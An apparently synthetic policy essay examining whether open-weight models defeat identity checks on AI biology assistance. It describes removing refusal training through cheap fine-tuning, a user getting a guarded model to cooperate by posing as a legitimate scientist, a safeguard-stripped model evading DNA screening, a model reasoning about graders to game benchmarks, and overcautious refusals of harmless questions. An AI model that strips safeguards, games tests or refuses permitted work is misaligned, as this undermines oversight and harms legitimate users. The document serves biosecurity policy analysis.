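# Whether open-weight models make identity checks for biology assistance futile

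## Identity checks for biology assistance and the argument that open weights defeat them

Several AI companies now give their most capable biology assistance only to users whose identity, employer and purpose they have verified. This is also called know-your-customer checking, a term from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their clients are. The aim is to let a vaccine researcher ask detailed questions about a pathogen while keeping the same answers from someone who wants to build a weapon. The usual objection is that anyone these companies turn away can download a model that another developer has published.

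Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor what they ask, refuse them or cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it without oversight. Developers of both kinds commonly use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work, and someone who has the weights can also use it to undo refusal training.

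### What OpenAI and Anthropic gate

OpenAI runs two programmes for biologists. One gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models for biological work, under terms set out in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. On the form, the organisation also vouches that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

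The other programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life-sciences research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply, as can labs at US universities, through their principal investigator. There are two levels of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and interpreting protocols, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. A lab with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research. A subscription alone does not give access, and one lab's approval does not extend to other labs just because they share a university email domain. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*,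 OpenAI says it makes exceptions because its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, a classifier (a smaller AI system that looks for such requests) catches the query and the service passes it to a less capable fallback model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5 and then narrowed the restrictions. In its tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions, while professional research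 and drug development remained restricted.

The August announcement gives two reasons for restricting biology assistance. The first is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The second is that harmful and beneficial requests look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A competent attacker can therefore phrase a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. This is a slightly awkward argument for identity checks, since states are the attackers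 best placed to supply real scientists whose affiliations would pass them.

On 27 August Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for Mythos, developed with the US government, and that other biologists and chemists would stay on Opus-class models for the time being. In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* named it the Life Sciences Verification Program and limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. When the company released version 5.2 on 9 November, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical research organisations to apply through a "recently expanded" programme. Participants get safeguards that Anthropic designed for professional research and development, and its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for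 safety monitoring. Mythos costs the same per token as Fable, but a verified biologist has to complete paperwork and give up some privacy.

### Why check the user and not the content

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the general case for this kind of arrangement, focusing on protein design tools. It proposes three tiers, modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. First, research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. Second, the provider screens the tool's output by comparing sequences with known ones and checking their likely function. Third, the provider monitors each user's behavior over time for activity that does not match their declared research.

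The proposal relies mainly on checking people because inspecting content works badly in biology. A filter can recognise a sequence that resembles one on a list of known hazards, but nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do, so a new threat may pass the filter because it is new. Checking who asked, and who vouched for them, does not require that prediction. The proposal still keeps a content screen as its middle tier, so it differs from existing practice in emphasis.

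The companies' systems resemble the scheme in some respects. OpenAI relies on the institution to oversee its own users, and Anthropic retains data for 30 days, which makes it possible to notice a pattern that no single query would reveal. All of these measures depend on a provider standing between the user and the model, and there is no provider when a person runs a model on their own hardware.

### The circumvention argument

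Set out in steps, the argument that open-weight models defeat identity checks runs as follows.

1. A refused user can get an open-weight model.
2. That model's safeguards are weak, or the user can remove them.
3. The model is about as useful as the closed one for the dangerous task.
4. So the identity check prevents little.

There is no serious dispute that people can get open-weight models without an identity check. The largest ones need more than a laptop, but a user can rent the hardware. Biological AI models, which developers train on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are if anything easier to get without a check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had safeguards of any kind. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully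 open source. Identity checks at OpenAI or Anthropic do not restrict access to these open-source tools.

Those tools only partly support the critics' argument, because using them well takes skill. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, it gave the model open-source design and folding software. Nearly half of the resulting designs worked across 12 targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Anyone can download that software for free, but the closed model supplied skill in using it, which a user refused access to the model would still lack.

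Experiments can also settle whether a model's safeguards are weak or removable. Researchers can count how often the model refuses, and they can try retraining it to comply, as a team did with Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. Removal can take more or less labour and money, but the amount becomes important only if the model refuses reliably to begin with.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the open-weight model is "about as useful", which is a matter of degree with no agreed threshold. A model might match the best closed system at explaining a textbook method but fall well short at working out why an experiment failed. Such gaps vary by task even among one company's models. On a protein-binding test, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, at 82.6%. Those scores are close, but a test of legitimate design work cannot establish that the two models are equally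 close on dangerous tasks. The baseline is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

The critics and Anthropic contradict each other on this point. If Fable 5 offered attackers capabilities they could not find elsewhere in August 2026, then no open-weight model was about as useful at the time for the tasks Anthropic had in mind. If one was, Anthropic overstated its reason for the gate. The existence of open-weight models does not establish which side is right.

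The conclusion is therefore vague too. If an open-weight model gives an attacker most of the help that the closed one would, the identity check still withholds the rest. Whether that counts as "little" depends on whether the attacker could have managed that part alone.

### How often open-weight models refuse

The best evidence on how weak safeguards are comes from BioTIER, a test that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio released in July 2026. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes how 15 specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. They sorted the prompts by who should get an answer. A model should refuse everyone on the 249 prompts about the highest-risk information, answer only verified researchers on the 149 about dual-use research, and answer everyone on the 144 about harmless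 biology, some of which is close to the boundary.

Identity checks exist for that middle set. A developer who cannot tell users apart must either refuse all 149 prompts, which denies legitimate scientists help they need, or answer them all, which gives the public help it should not have. The other two sets don't need identity checks, because developers should refuse the worst requests and answer the harmless ones whoever is asking.

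SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models from 10 major developers, released between 2022 and 2026. Two sets contained prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. On these, the least cautious model declined under 10% of prompts and the most cautious declined almost all. Every open-weight model in the sample, whatever its ability, declined fewer than half, and SecureBio got this result without removing any safeguards. The highest refusal rate among the open-weight models is an upper limit on what an attacker would face, because an attacker would look for the most permissive capable model.

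Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%, so the permissive models' leniency did not make them more useful to science. The overcautious models mostly refused harmless questions that were close to dangerous material, which suggests that a developer could make a model refuse considerably more often without shutting out students and doctors.

Part of the gap between closed and open-weight models probably comes from where the safeguards are located. During the three months SecureBio spent finishing the work, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added a layer of refusals to the model's API. Its answers to harmless prompts did not get worse. Google could make this change overnight for every user, but a developer who has published weights cannot add a filter to copies already on other people's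 machines. The same flexibility also lets companies loosen safeguards, and two other closed models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, refused less over the same period.

SecureBio conditionally agrees with the critics, writing that even the most robust closed-model safeguards "offer little practical security if highly capable ...". BioTIER is good evidence that the alternatives are permissive. As evidence that they are also highly capable, SecureBio relies on a separate estimate that closed models lead open-weight ones by only around four months, which the 542 prompts did not test.

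*BioTIER* (2026) points out that refusal tests measure whether a model responds and do not measure what it knows or can produce. A confident wrong answer counts as a failure to refuse, just as a correct one does, and SecureBio still lists grading the quality of responses as future work. The paper also notes an important gap between how well models do on tests of biological knowledge and what they contribute in a real laboratory. Many of the models that refused least were older or smaller ones, whose answers an attacker would have the least reason to trust.

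## The 2023 Llama 2 study and the dispute over open release

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues at MIT and SecureBio published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* The study tested what happens when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-70B, and asks it for help with a biological weapon.

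### The hackathon

The team recruited 17 people from around Boston. Some knew no biology, and others were doing graduate research in synthetic biology, though not in virology. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2 in parallel and could search the web for papers the models mentioned. One version was Meta's own chat model. Independent developers had fine-tuned the other, which the team called "Spicy", to answer without regard for ethics or consequences. The team chose the 1918 virus as a precaution. Its descendants still circulate, so most people have some immunity, and the team estimated a chance of about 95% that a release would fail to spread.

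The 17 participants had to state openly that they were bioterrorists, and 11 kept strictly to this rule. No real attacker would announce this, but the rule let the team use Llama 2, whose safeguards were weak, to learn about later models whose safeguards worked. Llama 2 might answer an innocent-sounding question about a dangerous subject, but it almost always refused when the user declared a wish to kill people.

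Meta's version refused nearly every such request, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about law or ethics. The team scored the chat logs against a private checklist of what someone would need to know. Nobody collected enough to obtain the virus, though one participant came very close. The researchers then asked the Spicy model directly for whatever participants had missed and found that it could supply every item. They also reported that it could lead a user through the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could spot and ignore its mistakes. The participants mostly could not, and they lost a lot of time to facts and citations the models had made up.

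One participant also got the guarded version to cooperate by posing as a scientist with a legitimate project, the kind of claim an identity check is meant to test.

The cost figures are the most reliable part of the paper. Meta had reported using about 1.72 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to train the model. A server with eight such chips rented for $15 to $25 an hour, so the same training would have cost an outsider roughly $3–6 million. The fine-tuning that removed the safeguards cost about $200, less than a ten-thousandth as much. The team spent about $20 more training the Spicy version on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it.

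### One premise, two conclusions

Gopal and colleagues expected later models to be too dangerous to publish, though they did not argue that Llama 2 was. They thought better safeguards would not help, because once weights are public it becomes "near impossible to prevent actors from fine-tuning". They expected closed models to stay safe as long as the developer monitored and repaired them and prevented users from modifying them.

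The team proposed that developers who released a frontier model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, be liable for any damage above a set number of deaths or sum of money, no matter who caused it. Owners of nuclear power plants already have this kind of liability. The team feared that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would instead hold liable whoever made and published the uncensored copy, who might well be anonymous. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Insurers would charge more for models with stronger biological capabilities, so riskier models would cost more to release, and lawmakers would not have to specify the tests.

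Critics of identity checks agree with Gopal and colleagues that released weights cannot keep their safeguards. Gopal and colleagues infer that developers should keep capable models closed, whereas the critics infer that guarding one closed model is pointless when other developers publish theirs. A government that could set rules for every developer would have good reason to prefer the first inference. A single company controls only its own models, so it needs to know how far its model is ahead of those already published, which a study of Llama 2 could not show.

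### The missing control group

The most detailed criticism came soon afterwards in *Propaganda or Science*, by 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn argues that anyone who wants to ban open models because of bioweapons must show that the models supply information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that lacking it is a real obstacle to building a weapon. With atomic bombs, for example, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium and do not restrict physics textbooks.

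No group in the hackathon attempted the task with only a search engine, so it is impossible to tell how much the model contributed to what participants found. The researchers had drawn up their checklist from public sources, so an expert, at least, could find everything on it without a model. 1a3orn adds that an experiment designed this way could never have produced a result in favour of open models, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded both several groups calling for limits on open release and much of the research those groups cited. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that their claim was about ease, since models simplify information and put it in one place even when all of it is public. 1a3orn answered with a parody in which worried biologists make the same case against Google Search.

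After readers objected to the extra training on virology papers, the team said in a second version of the paper that this training had made no real difference. But 1a3orn pointed out that the paper contained no experiment comparing the model with and without that training.

One of the study's authors replied in the comments, agreeing that a search-only group would have made the work more rigorous and saying that the team had discussed one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper does not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that language models are "basically cheap domain experts" who can explain an experimental design as a tutor would. People who are confident that such models will not help with bioweapons, the author said, should ask whether they would also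 bet on zero impact in drug research.

1a3orn doubted that a tutor for weapons would be much more useful than a tutor for biotechnology in general, and thought that speeding up everyone's lab work, including terrorists', would probably leave the world better off. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology argued that the barriers are mostly practical. The study's author had answered a similar objection by saying that many practical problems come down to questions a beginner would ask a senior colleague, and that a model can answer those. Another commenter defended the study on the more modest ground that small inconveniences deter people, so a model can add risk even if each fact in it could be found with a few hours of searching.

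A SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers keep some of their evidence private because it would help attackers, so outsiders see a weaker case than the one that convinced the researchers. 1a3orn accepted this but replied that people who seek laws based on secret information must be above reproach in the evidence and reasoning they do publish.

A commenter who favoured open source made the remark that has held up best, calling the claim that AI is no use for bioweapons "ultimately a losing argument". Models were becoming helpful at many things, and the commenter saw no reason why weapons should be an exception. Evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with things in general would change the commenter's mind about open release.

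The study shows that a refused user could cheaply make an open-weight model answer. Its $200 figure is the cost of the fine-tuning, so the lack of a comparison group with only internet access does not affect it. But without that group, the study cannot show whether the answers were more useful than what people could find online, which limits what it can contribute to the dispute over identity checks. Later uplift trials included such a group to try to measure this.

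### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is a more formal version of 1a3orn's first requirement. It is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, including the internet and earlier models, already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst using it first specifies the threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then asks what risk open models add, how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and what assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to research on several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, and found that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

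The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, used the same concept in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. The report considered, among other dangers, that such models might help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights at that point nor ruling out restrictions later, and that the government should collect evidence and stay ready to act. Hugging Face, whose site is the usual place to download open-weight models, had argued for openness in the consultation before the report. One advocate of gathering evidence first, as summarized by the law professor Farahany, observes that people worried about bias want open weights so that researchers can audit them, while people worried about catastrophe want closed ones, and that neither side has the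 evidence it needs.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but its baseline includes earlier models, so each capable release lowers the marginal risk of the next. Every developer can truthfully report adding little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. People who make the circumvention argument apply the same reasoning to closed models when they say that dropping the identity check would add little risk, given what anyone can already download.

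Someone who defends open release by saying that open models offer almost nothing beyond a search engine will have trouble also arguing that attackers can use them to get around identity checks. If open models add so little, they are a poor substitute for a closed model that would help an attacker. The two claims are consistent only if closed models are harmless too, and in that case companies have no reason to check anyone's identity, whether or not open weights exist.

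### What Meta says about biology

Meta is the largest American company to have publicly championed open release. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could scrutinise them, and that anyone assessing their harm should measure it against what a person can quickly find with a search engine. His case was partly commercial. He said that Meta's business does not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost its rivals (Fortune, 2025).

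In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic biological or chemical attack, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that in July 2025 Zuckerberg cited "safety concerns" and wrote that the company would have to be "rigorous" in choosing what to open source. Asked whether he had changed his mind, he replied that Meta had never published everything.

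Zuckerberg argued for open release again in August 2026. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* asks whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or "a tool that empowers everyone". According to Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he warned against control by a select few and wanted advanced AI "broadly distributed". According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he held that broad access to powerful systems can deal with many problems, including cybersecurity, as the history of open-source software suggests. But for biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on the responsible deployment of advanced models. The distinction is reasonable, because a defender can patch software within hours but nobody can make a population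 immune that quickly.

Since then, Meta has released the weights of only some of its models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October it published Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

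Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds in the company's current framework and received additional safety training because its weights would be public. The announcement gives no separate result for biology. It also invites developers to tune the model further, and the makers of the Spicy version used further tuning to undo Meta's safety training in 2023. Testing would have to show whether the new training holds up better. Meta's phrase "strong safeguards" could mean only that the model refuses reliably as shipped.

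None of these parties claims that identity checks on closed models are futile. Zuckerberg wants release to stay largely unrestricted, Kapoor and colleagues want better evidence, and the NTIA wanted to watch and wait. 1a3orn comes closest, with a different argument. The study's author had written in the comment thread that "some combination of KYC [identity checks] and safeguards for models behind APIs" could address a significant part of the risk. 1a3orn objected that most of the relevant lab questions sound innocent, so a closed model will answer them for anybody. If that is right, an attacker doesn't need to download a model. But the objection applies mainly to filters that judge the wording of a request. It is weaker against a company that restricts a whole field of professional biology to verified users, as Anthropic did in 2026.

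### What governments can still restrict

A government can switch off a closed model, and in June 2026 the US government came close to doing so. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A working identity check would have given it a less drastic option. Nobody can switch off published weights, but Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, though only at the right chokepoints.

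Computing power is one candidate. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule adding export controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that offer remote access to computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Such controls can make it harder to train the next model, but they do much less to stop people from running an existing one, since Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers.

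Hosting companies could also check identities. Many people use open-weight models through a commercial service, and Meta's announcement lists seven such services. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for open weights and against export controls, but it also points policymakers to the firms that provide access to models. A government could require those firms to verify customers who want help with advanced biology. This would cover people who lack suitable hardware, but not those who can run the models themselves.

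Controls can also apply to physical materials, as they do to uranium. Rules can require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and this screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a library.

Restricting publication is legally harder, at least in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections regardless. In the EU, the AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and proposes that policymakers set release terms for each model according to its risks, instead of trying to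 keep particular people away from public information. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a middle position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but arguing that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do.

Readers of 1a3orn's essay disagreed about the insurance proposal. 1a3orn regarded it as a ban in effect, and guessed that if the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, hardly anyone would have released any. One commenter thought it fairer than a ban, because insurance would be cheap for a model whose risks were demonstrably low. The commenter who had raised lawsuits worried that holding insurance would itself make a developer a target for them, even if the developer was not at fault.

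### The debate in China

American liability rules would have limited reach over the Chinese developers who matter most here. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, leaving out Muse Spark Open and a model that the American company Reflection announced in the same week. He estimated that those two models had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Seven senators have urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, according to an article in Lawfare, but people outside the United States could still download them whatever the department decided.

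In July, Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that researchers think Beijing must weigh the security risks of open weights against an innovation strategy that has relied on them. The article was prompted by Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the newspaper that as the biosecurity risks of open-weight models approach those of Mythos, China may find the models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

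That is an outside scholar's forecast, not Chinese policy. If Beijing acted as forecast, the open models already in circulation would remain available, but stronger ones would appear more slowly, and closed models would keep their lead over open ones for longer. Identity checks in the United States would then be more useful.

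## The case for checking users of the strongest closed models anyway

An identity check withholds only what open-weight models cannot yet do, so its value depends on the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag gives people time to prepare, a check may still be worth having even though attackers will eventually get around it. Defenders of checks also argue that the checks expose suspicious users, even if those users later download an open-weight model.

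### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* objects that the four-month figure uses "a generous definition of catching up". The estimate does depend on how a gap in scores is converted into time. Epoch compares the average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

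The lag in cyber capabilities is somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had earlier found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

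These figures give the age of the closed model that the best open one has matched. They do not show how long a company's newest model will stay ahead, which is what the company wants to know when deciding whom to admit. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found it well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

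In 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by roughly 8–10 months on benchmarks whose questions are private, against 4–6 months on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers can tune a model towards a public test, or fail to keep its questions out of the training data. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test of software engineering, but 36 points below it on an unpublished test that CAISI had written itself. The two tests differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap. Poor hosting may also exaggerate the lag on private tests, because testers often run open models through outside companies that sometimes serve them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

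### Biology has no lag figure of its own

AISI says not to extrapolate from its cyber results to other capabilities, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag between open and closed models in biology. SecureBio cites a four-month lead in its BioTIER announcement, but that figure matches Epoch's general one, and SecureBio does not describe it as a measurement of biology. SecureBio is well placed to measure the lag, because its public dashboard covers nine companies' models over more than three years and includes a Bio Capabilities Index built by the same method as Epoch's index. But it did not give an estimate of the lag when it announced the dashboard.

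Individual test scores allow a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test asks about routine laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot them, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. A score of 33% beats the median expert. SecureBio measured 56.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 60% for that model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 59.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had said it would publish K3's weights at the end of July, so the lag on this test would be about a month.

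That estimate of the lag is probably too short. Different teams ran the tests with different settings, and Reflection AI itself cautions that the scores do not show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 performed close to Opus 4.6, a model from February, on nearly all of the company's benchmarks in drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. That would make the lag five or six months. LatchBio also noticed that K3 kept reasoning about how a "grader" would mark its work, even when there was no grader, which is a reason to distrust its scores on familiar kinds of test.

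The estimated lag of one to six months is too imprecise to settle much, and like Anthropic's protein-binding scores, it comes from legitimate biology.

### What a few months can buy

The policy researcher Helen Toner made the best-known argument for valuing a temporary lead in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner distinguishes keeping up with the frontier, which costs more each year, from reaching a fixed level of capability, which quickly gets cheaper after someone first does it. Helping a novice make a known pathogen is a fixed level of capability. Restrictions can delay its spread for a while, but as the cost falls, they have to become more invasive to keep working. Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year is consistent with this.

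Toner concludes that governments should treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, sketches measures for biology that include tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders, flu vaccines and antivirals that work against many strains, factories that can scale up quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease surveillance. The plan also has a place for limited restrictions, which lengthen the buffer, and for work that forecasts dangerous capabilities early.

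Toner thus agrees with the critics that access controls will eventually fail, but disagrees that they are useless until then. An identity check is one of the least restrictive controls possible, since legitimate researchers keep their access.

Four to seven months is too short to develop a vaccine and build the factories to make it, though. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. In four to seven months, a government could buy masks or require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, if it had already done the planning. The lag can still help longer projects because it recurs. Each new level of capability reaches the public some months later than it otherwise would, which gives a vaccine programme that began two years ago more time to progress before that level arrives.

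Screening also needs to improve during the buffer, because models are getting better at defeating it. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed, the model usually found a way past one commercial screening algorithm. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, and the version with safeguards refused the task. Still, defenders can get this kind of early warning from a closed model before an open one makes the same ability available to everyone.

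Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the preparations too hard, to prevent an attack. If nobody prepares, the lag only delays the added risk by a few months.

### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone attempting a biological attack has a 1% chance of success unaided, 3% with the best open-weight model and 4% with the best closed one. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 10 would succeed without AI and 40 with the closed model. If the company turned these people away and they all downloaded the open model instead, 30 would succeed, so the check would prevent 10 of the 30 additional attacks.

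The checks leave two-thirds of the danger AI adds, but they prevent a quarter of the successful attacks. Whether ten fewer successful attacks in a thousand justify the paperwork depends on how many people each attack would kill, and for a pandemic pathogen that number could be enormous.

The benefit falls to zero when the open model catches up and both give 4%. It is also zero if the open model is already good enough for the task, because the closed model's extra ability then makes no difference and both give 3%. This can happen while the closed model still leads on every benchmark, so a lag on a general index cannot prove that a check is useful. The benefit is larger for an attacker who can't get the open model to do anything useful, because that person falls back to 1% and the check averts all three points.

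Identity checks also let some attackers through. If half of the attackers who apply pass, the average benefit in the original example drops to half a point. The public version of the closed model must also withhold the dangerous help, and refusals are unreliable. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. In its earlier tests of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that some refusals still contained part of the answer.

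The three percentages would differ between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. Organised groups can do much more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small improvement may matter more in their hands. Insiders are the hardest case for an identity check because they have real credentials, so they pass it and get the full 4%.

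Suppose the open model in the example catches up after six months. The checks stop helping directly at that point, but DNA screening and other defences put in place during those months keep working. If they halve every attacker's chances, the open model gives its users a 2% chance of success instead of 4%.

### What monitoring catches

A refused user may be worth knowing about even if the refusal does not stop them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of attempted biological misuse. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users had got around regional blocks and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Fox Business'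 *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* calls the users researchers and reports that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

These cases are the best public evidence that monitoring a closed model can uncover suspicious biological work. The work could have aided weapons development, but Anthropic does not claim that it did. The cases cannot show how many users Anthropic missed. The company also cautioned that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

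The cases support monitoring more directly than they support identity checks. Almost all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos ones, so Anthropic caught these users largely on models that did not require the biology programme's vetting. A check would have tied each account to a verified name and employer, making bans harder to evade and tips to the police more useful. It would also have required people who were disguising their location to prove who they were. Some would have given up, though a real researcher with a plausible project might have passed.

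The obvious objection is that people who switch to open-weight models can no longer be monitored. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* puts this strongly, saying that with capable models running on local hardware, the detection of misuse "has gone out the window". A careful attacker might never apply to a closed programme, so monitoring will mostly catch people who are careless or who badly need the best model.

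The number of people who badly need the closed model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. An attacker has a reason to risk being noticed while the closed model is much better, but not once an open one is nearly as good. Detection is therefore a weaker second argument for identity checks than it first appears, because it loses force as the lag shrinks, just as the argument from the lag itself does.

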